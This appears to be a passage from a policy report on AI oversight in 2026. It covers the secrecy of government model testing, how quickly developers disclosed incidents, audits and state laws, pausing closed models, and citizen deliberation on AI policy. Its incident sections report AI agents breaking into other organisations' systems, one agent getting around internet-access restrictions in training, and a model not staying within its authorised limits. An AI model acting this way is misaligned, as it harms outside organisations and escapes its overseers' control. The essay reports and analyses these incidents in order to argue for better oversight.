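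Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British AI Security Institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies left out, or that it passed on privately. Outsiders can't tell, so they can't judge whether CAISI is doing its job. Transformer also reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the June order against Anthropic.

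### What secrecy protects

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the framework, so the case for secrecy comes mostly from other people. Their arguments concern dangerous findings, trade secrets and speed.

A report that describes a working attack would help attackers. Published test questions would also lose much of their value, because developers could train their models on them. *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor column, adds that the programme is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which any government would want to keep private.

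These are good reasons to classify the questions and the detailed results, but not to hide a plain description of the threshold, the number of models tested, how long the tests took, or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The British institute published how often Mythos Preview solved its expert puzzles and took over a simulated network, and nobody could use those percentages to carry out an attack. When a finding has to stay secret for a while, the government could publish a hash of the report immediately and the report itself after the repairs, as Anthropic did with unrepaired software flaws.

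If the Semafor column is right about the programme's purpose, a further problem is that an intelligence agency might want to use the abilities it is assessing, which could affect its judgement of who else should have them. There is no public evidence that this has happened at the NSA, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

Trade secrets are a good reason to protect a developer's training methods and its plans for unreleased products, but not the framework. It contains the government's rules, and officials showed it to several competitors at once. Keeping it from everyone else helps the companies that saw it. A start-up that hasn't seen it can't tell whether its next model would count as a covered frontier model or how to prepare. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and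 that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

The framework was already finished in August, so publishing it online would not have delayed any tests, and officials could have posted a new version whenever they changed it. One argument against formal rules is that they slow companies down and soon become outdated. David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could delay new models, whoever runs it. These concerns may be a reason to keep the tests short and revise them often, but not to withhold the framework.

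A better argument, which the government has not made publicly, is that companies will be more candid in private. Since the programme is voluntary, a developer that expects embarrassing headlines can stop sharing its models. This may justify giving developers a chance to respond before officials publish a finding, and holding some findings back until after a model's release. The same problem is also a serious criticism of voluntary testing, because the government can't insist on publication if it depends on the companies' goodwill.

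The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would leave the classified tests in place. Because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, the paper recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings, suitable staff and no financial dependence on AI companies. The paper also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would catch technical errors and make favouritism harder, at little risk to security. But the research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be much more independent of the companies than of the government.

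### How long the public waited

The incidents of 2026 are the best available evidence of how the holders behave when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed its role before the end of July. Detailed reports followed on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified the agents.

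One of those reports was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The public learned far more from this than from anything the federal programme has produced, and OpenAI deserves some credit for that. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet.

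Anthropic's case is more worrying in one respect, which is how long the public may have waited to hear about it. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If the first breach also happened in April, the public heard about it between 91 and 120 days later. That interval includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the breach and the time it then took to disclose it. Better monitoring would shorten the first, but a company that notices promptly and keeps quiet needs a legal duty to report.

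Under either explanation, the public lacked important information in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing over whether outsiders could misuse Fable 5. Nobody had told the public that Anthropic's own tests were reaching real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident.

OpenAI disclosed an incident more quickly that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this within five days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Around the same time, the company disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

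| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, later in July from OpenAI |
| First of three Anthropic breaches | Apparently April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

These three incidents are a strong reason to doubt that the holders always know what their models are doing. They are too few to show a trend, though, and others may have gone undisclosed.

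### Who would see what

Several kinds of outside check now exist or are on their way. They differ most in where the information ends up.

| Check | Who sees the information | Who can act on it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing programme | The developer, the NSA and other agencies | The developer, under whatever pressure officials apply | Almost nothing |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | The evaluators and the developer | The developer | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
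| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's board | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office receives incident reports | The attorney general, who can seek fines | Safety plans, summaries of risk assessments and anonymised annual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The attorney general, who can seek fines | Safety plans and an annual report |
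| Redrafted FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators and whoever receives incident reports | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory may spot a badly configured test before it does damage. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators on 12 September, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. This could give outsiders a much better view than a month of testing before release. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access has a reason to be tactful. The arrangement will be much more useful if evaluators can publish without the company's approval and take urgent concerns to a regulator.

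Seventeen days later, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a board committee. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

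The accord would have been relevant to the summer's break-ins, because it specifically calls for companies to stop their models from getting into other people's systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, agree on a narrow test and truthfully announce that it had passed. Shareholders accept audits of company accounts by firms that the company pays, but those auditors follow common standards and publish an opinion.

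On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies also plan to meet regularly to write standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Having a government body write the standards instead would avoid much of that problem.

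State laws can compel companies to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The federal programme does not include such summaries. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for an incident report. If that rule had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell the state.

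Neither deadline would have made OpenAI notice its agents any sooner, because both run from when the developer discovers the incident. California's definition is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody may not count, even if it reveals a lot about a company's control over its models. Readers of California's anonymised summaries may learn that an incident happened but not whose model to be careful with.

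Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. An auditor can look for incidents that a company has missed and so couldn't report. The value of the audits will depend on who can read them and whether an auditor who finds something serious can tell anyone besides the client. In October, California's governor signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified one.

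Companies would prefer one federal rule to several state ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the body through which American brokers police themselves, and companies would have a significant say in its safety reviews, according to The Straits Times. Such a regulator could be quick and well informed, but giving developers so much influence would make it a poor remedy for their failure to notice or disclose problems.

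The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes internal risk management and independent evaluation by third parties. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is redrafting it to require more incident reporting, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The redraft would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. The bill's prospects have improved because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The president could still veto it.

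If the bill followed California's definition of an incident, it would miss many cases that matter here. A better definition would cover any case where a developer's model accesses outsiders' systems without authorisation, including during tests. The developer would tell the victim and the regulator at once and the public soon afterwards, leaving out any details that would help someone repeat the attack.

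### Pausing a closed model

Defenders of closed models can reply that mistakes like these are at least correctable. OpenAI could stop its agents after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Z.ai could not have recalled GLM-5.3.

OpenAI used this power several times in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the part of its training that prepares new models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only once confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

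These decisions were a sacrifice for a company with competitors close behind it, and they are evidence that a holder can put safety ahead of a release. But they came after two serious security failures that had drawn worldwide attention. It is harder to predict what OpenAI would do if only its own staff knew about a problem, or if stopping for six months meant losing its lead.

A company can also pause or correct a hosted model that anyone may use, as the reversal of the GPT-4o update showed. The ability to pause is therefore a reason to prefer hosted models to open weights, but not a reason to restrict who may use a hosted model. It doesn't justify secrecy either, since outsiders who knew about a problem sooner could press the company to stop sooner.

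Outsiders currently can't confirm that a pause has happened. OpenAI decided what to stop, which safeguards would be enough and when to start again, and no outside body had to agree. The public learned from a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released as planned.

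## Experiments in letting ordinary citizens judge AI policy

If OpenAI had published its test results for GPT-6.1 Astra in September, outsiders could have debated whether the company was right to hold the model back. The case for giving ordinary citizens a part in the decision is less obvious, since most of them know very little about how AI works. Philosophers have long argued about whether uninformed people should have a say in politics. Since 2023, researchers have also tested what happens when members of the public learn about AI before giving their opinions.

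### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In outline, he argues:

1. Governments force their decisions on everyone, including people who never agreed to them, and bad decisions can ruin lives.
2. People therefore have a right to competent decision-makers who act in good faith. A defendant has the same right against jurors who ignored the evidence, even if their verdict happens to be correct.
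3. Most voters know little about politics, and many reason about it like sports fans. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so they have little reason to do better.
4. If some form of epistocracy would produce better decisions than democracy does, people should prefer it.

Brennan considers, for example, giving extra votes to people who pass a test or letting a council of well-informed citizens veto laws. He does not claim to know that any of these ideas would work better in practice.

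AI seems to support his argument. Voters have direct experience of schools and taxes, but few have seen what a model can do with its safeguards removed. However, his argument does not justify those who control frontier AI now. It requires good faith as well as competence, and a company that profits from a release is a poor judge of it, however much its engineers know. Experts can also be badly wrong about a new subject. Hong and colleagues, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in their laboratory trial.

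Somebody would also have to decide who counts as knowledgeable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on how people want governments to regulate AI, rated respondents as highly knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions correctly. The answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. That may be enough for sorting survey responses, but passing such a test wouldn't qualify anyone to decide whether to publish a model that might help design a virus. AI developers would probably have to help write a harder exam, which would give them influence over who oversees them.

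### Two replies to Brennan

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large, varied group can decide better than a few clever people who think alike, because its members notice different problems. Some of the volunteer programmers who received Anthropic's reports of software flaws asked the company to slow down. If one of them had been on the committee that planned the project, that person might have predicted this without knowing anything about neural networks.

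Landemore relies partly on a theorem in which a random group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best ones. The theorem assumes that everyone in the group is reasonably competent and agrees on what would be an improvement. People who disagree about how much risk to accept in return for cheaper models do not meet the second condition.

Other critics of epistocracy think people have a right to a say in risks that others impose on them, even if they judge those risks poorly. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent. The philosopher David Estlund makes the related argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others.

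The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient decides mainly about their own body, while a voter who favours publishing a dangerous model also puts strangers at risk. If everyone at risk could veto a shared decision, nobody could make one, so each person can only have a right to a share in the decision. That right would also belong to more people than any government consults, since hospitals in Brazil are as exposed to an American model as hospitals in the United States.

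### When a poorly informed majority gets it right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each independently has a probability *p* of choosing it. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101.

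C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. The same formula, adjusted for other group sizes, gives these results.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |

If each citizen is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of the 101 citizens is right more often than a single expert who is right 80% of the time. Five such experts who judge independently and vote would be right 94% of the time, which is more often than the 101 citizens but less often than the 1,001.

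Nearly every assumption here is harder to defend when the subject is new and technical. If voters share a misconception, they may be right less than half the time, in which case a larger electorate makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, people used to phone apps might assume that a developer can correct or withdraw any model, and would then underestimate the risk of publishing weights.

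Voters are not independent either, because few have their own experience of frontier models and many rely on the same news stories and advertisements. If the 101 voters formed five blocs of roughly equal size whose members always agreed, and each bloc had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 59% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists and that the ballot offers the right two options. A question such as how much privacy to give up for security may have no correct answer.

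Discussion can make a majority vote more or less accurate. Suppose it raises each person's chance of being right from 45% to 55% but turns 101 independent voters into five blocs. The majority's chance of being right rises from 16% to 59%. If the voters started at 55% and discussion raised them only to 60%, forming the same five blocs would lower the majority's chance from 84% to 68%. Discussion is therefore most useful where people start out badly mistaken.

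### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The company concedes that this method highlights its own "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles instead. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's.

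*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's version showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that citizens can write usable principles, but much weaker evidence about whether they could judge a dangerous release, because people can want a chatbot to be fair without having any technical knowledge.

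The participants also did not control the final text, because four of the paper's authors turned the public's statements into principles for training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, raises a different concern. It describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone else too.

### What people learn from deliberation

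Meta's forums on AI used deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing materials with arguments on both sides, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. For the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing proposals about chatbots, while a control group of 1,108 only completed the surveys. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the outcome. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and related subjects in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran with Meta.

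Both forums tested what participants knew. The American results were as follows.

| Question | Year | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI "hallucinations" are | 2023 | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| What AI "hallucinations" are | 2025 | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| What "frontier AI" means | 2025 | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| How chatbots work | 2023 | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| How AI models learn | 2025 | 40.0% | 47.2% |
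| What data language models use | 2023 | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| What data language models use | 2025 | 12.0% | 13.4% |

People learned the vocabulary much better than how the systems work. In 2025 only about one in eight correctly answered the question about data, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. Brazilians in the 2023 forum became slightly worse at explaining how chatbots work. The 2025 report does not compare the gains in knowledge with a control group's, so some of the gains may come from seeing the same questions twice.

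These results give Brennan some support. Someone who does not know what data a model learns from would struggle to judge a proposal to restrict virus data. But jurors in a medical negligence trial need to be able to weigh what surgeons tell them, not perform surgery themselves. The quizzes did not measure that skill, and there is no agreed list of correct policies for marking the participants' final opinions.

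The participants were also unusually willing to take part. In the United States in 2023, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 expressed interest. It invited 968 of them, and 393 took part. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education, but weighting cannot fully correct for the participants' interest in spending a weekend on AI policy. In Germany, participants already differed from the control group on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, though never by much.

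### Companies choose the questions

The most obvious objection to these forums is that Meta helped to organise them and had a commercial interest in the subject. It chose the four countries for 2023, and it sells AI glasses. A second forum in November 2025, on AI agents, involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as well as Meta. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the forum's 503 participants in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and wanted safeguards, such as a final approval, before trusting them with medical or financial tasks. These findings are useful to a company that designs agents, but they do not show whether participants would have let that company build or release them.

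The organisers had outside academics and non-profits check the briefing materials for the agents forum, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that elites cannot easily manipulate such groups through framing. Even so, 20% of American participants in the glasses forum agreed that the AI-moderated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The process in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) raises similar worries because it uses tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to help turn public input into policy. No one should rely solely on a company's model to interpret what the public wants from that company.

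Better framing doesn't make up for questions that the organisers never ask, but universities and governments can set a different agenda. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. A similar group could use the same method to consider who should have access to Mythos 5.

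### Results that bind nobody

Companies can also ignore citizens' answers. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the forum as a way for companies to understand what people expect, and contains no promise to follow the results.

Public bodies have made similarly weak commitments. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU countries finished a three-month panel on democratic resilience, which covered AI among many subjects. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that these will "inform" the Commission's work, so the Commission is free to reject all of them.

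A non-binding result may still have influence, because officials who ignore it can expect criticism. That pressure is weaker on a company whose customers have never heard of the forum. Making every recommendation binding would create a different problem, because voters can't remove a randomly chosen panel the way they can remove a bad legislator.

### Do the opinions last?

In the 2025 forum, opposition to AI glasses that record continuously and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7% of participants. Most of the increase came from people who had been undecided. The "don't know" group shrank by 9.4 percentage points and the middle group by 6.4, while support fell by only 2.2.

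Other views hardly changed. In 2023, American participants' support for letting people secretly use chatbots to help with their romantic relationships was 26.3% before they heard the arguments and 25.9% after. The Stanford lab treats such unchanged answers as considered judgements too, which seems fair.

Opinions about AI may change more over years than over a weekend of deliberation. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% in 2025. Deliberation raised the 2025 figure to 47.2%, still below the 2023 starting figure. The two forums had different participants, and neither forum's before-and-after surveys can show whether participants kept their new opinions for long. A government that based a ten-year rule on one assembly would therefore be taking a risk, though so would one that relied on a single election.

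### Polls on who should be in control

Anthropic's Public Record covers a similar subject to these experiments, but it is an ordinary opinion poll whose respondents received no briefing and did not discuss the questions with each other. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

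| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the last figure. The first figure counts less against Brennan's view than an advocate of public control might expect, though even independent experts fell short of a majority.

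Respondents also wanted the government to be involved, even though they did not trust it. 71% thought it should have a role in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But majorities favored more than a minimal role in only two of the survey's eight areas, privacy and child safety. The 71% therefore covers a wide range of opinions and should not count as support for model licensing. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) similarly finds broad demand for action but little agreement on who should take it.

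Support for regulation seems to persist when people hear a counterargument. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favoured all five domestic proposals for regulating AI. The same programme later surveyed 20,000 voters in 28 closely contested congressional districts. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties supported federal regulation in one of them, Colorado's 8th.

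None of these results shows whether people would let developers publish the weights of a frontier model. Someone who wants companies to face regulation might want a ban on open weights because they fear misuse, or might want open weights because they don't trust the companies.

### Wanting control and exercising it

Anthropic published its poll on 12 June 2026. That evening, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a private letter, which the 71% of respondents who wanted government involvement could not read in advance or vote on.

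Elections give people more power, though in a blunt form. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. Earlier CBS polling linked doubts about data centres to their effects on the environment and resources. The exit polls are good evidence that AI has become politically important, but they offer little guidance on who should have access to models.

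In an election, people also can't vote on AI separately from a candidate's other positions. Some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

Voters had the most direct control over data centre construction. Most local measures to restrict data centres passed, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some banned construction, while others only required approval. Residents can use such measures to protect their water and electricity supplies, but not to decide what happens inside data centres elsewhere, such as Google's in Malaysia, where the company has announced a $15 billion expansion.

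*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving a citizens' body more influence over the models themselves. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

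People might learn much more about how AI works in three months than in a weekend. The contracts would also give companies a reason to listen, although Anthropic has stayed in business since the Pentagon dropped it. But Frazier gives the government's testing centre a major role in preparing the training materials, and that centre now informally reports to a White House office. His council would also choose only the values that guide a model, and the developer would still decide who gets to use it.
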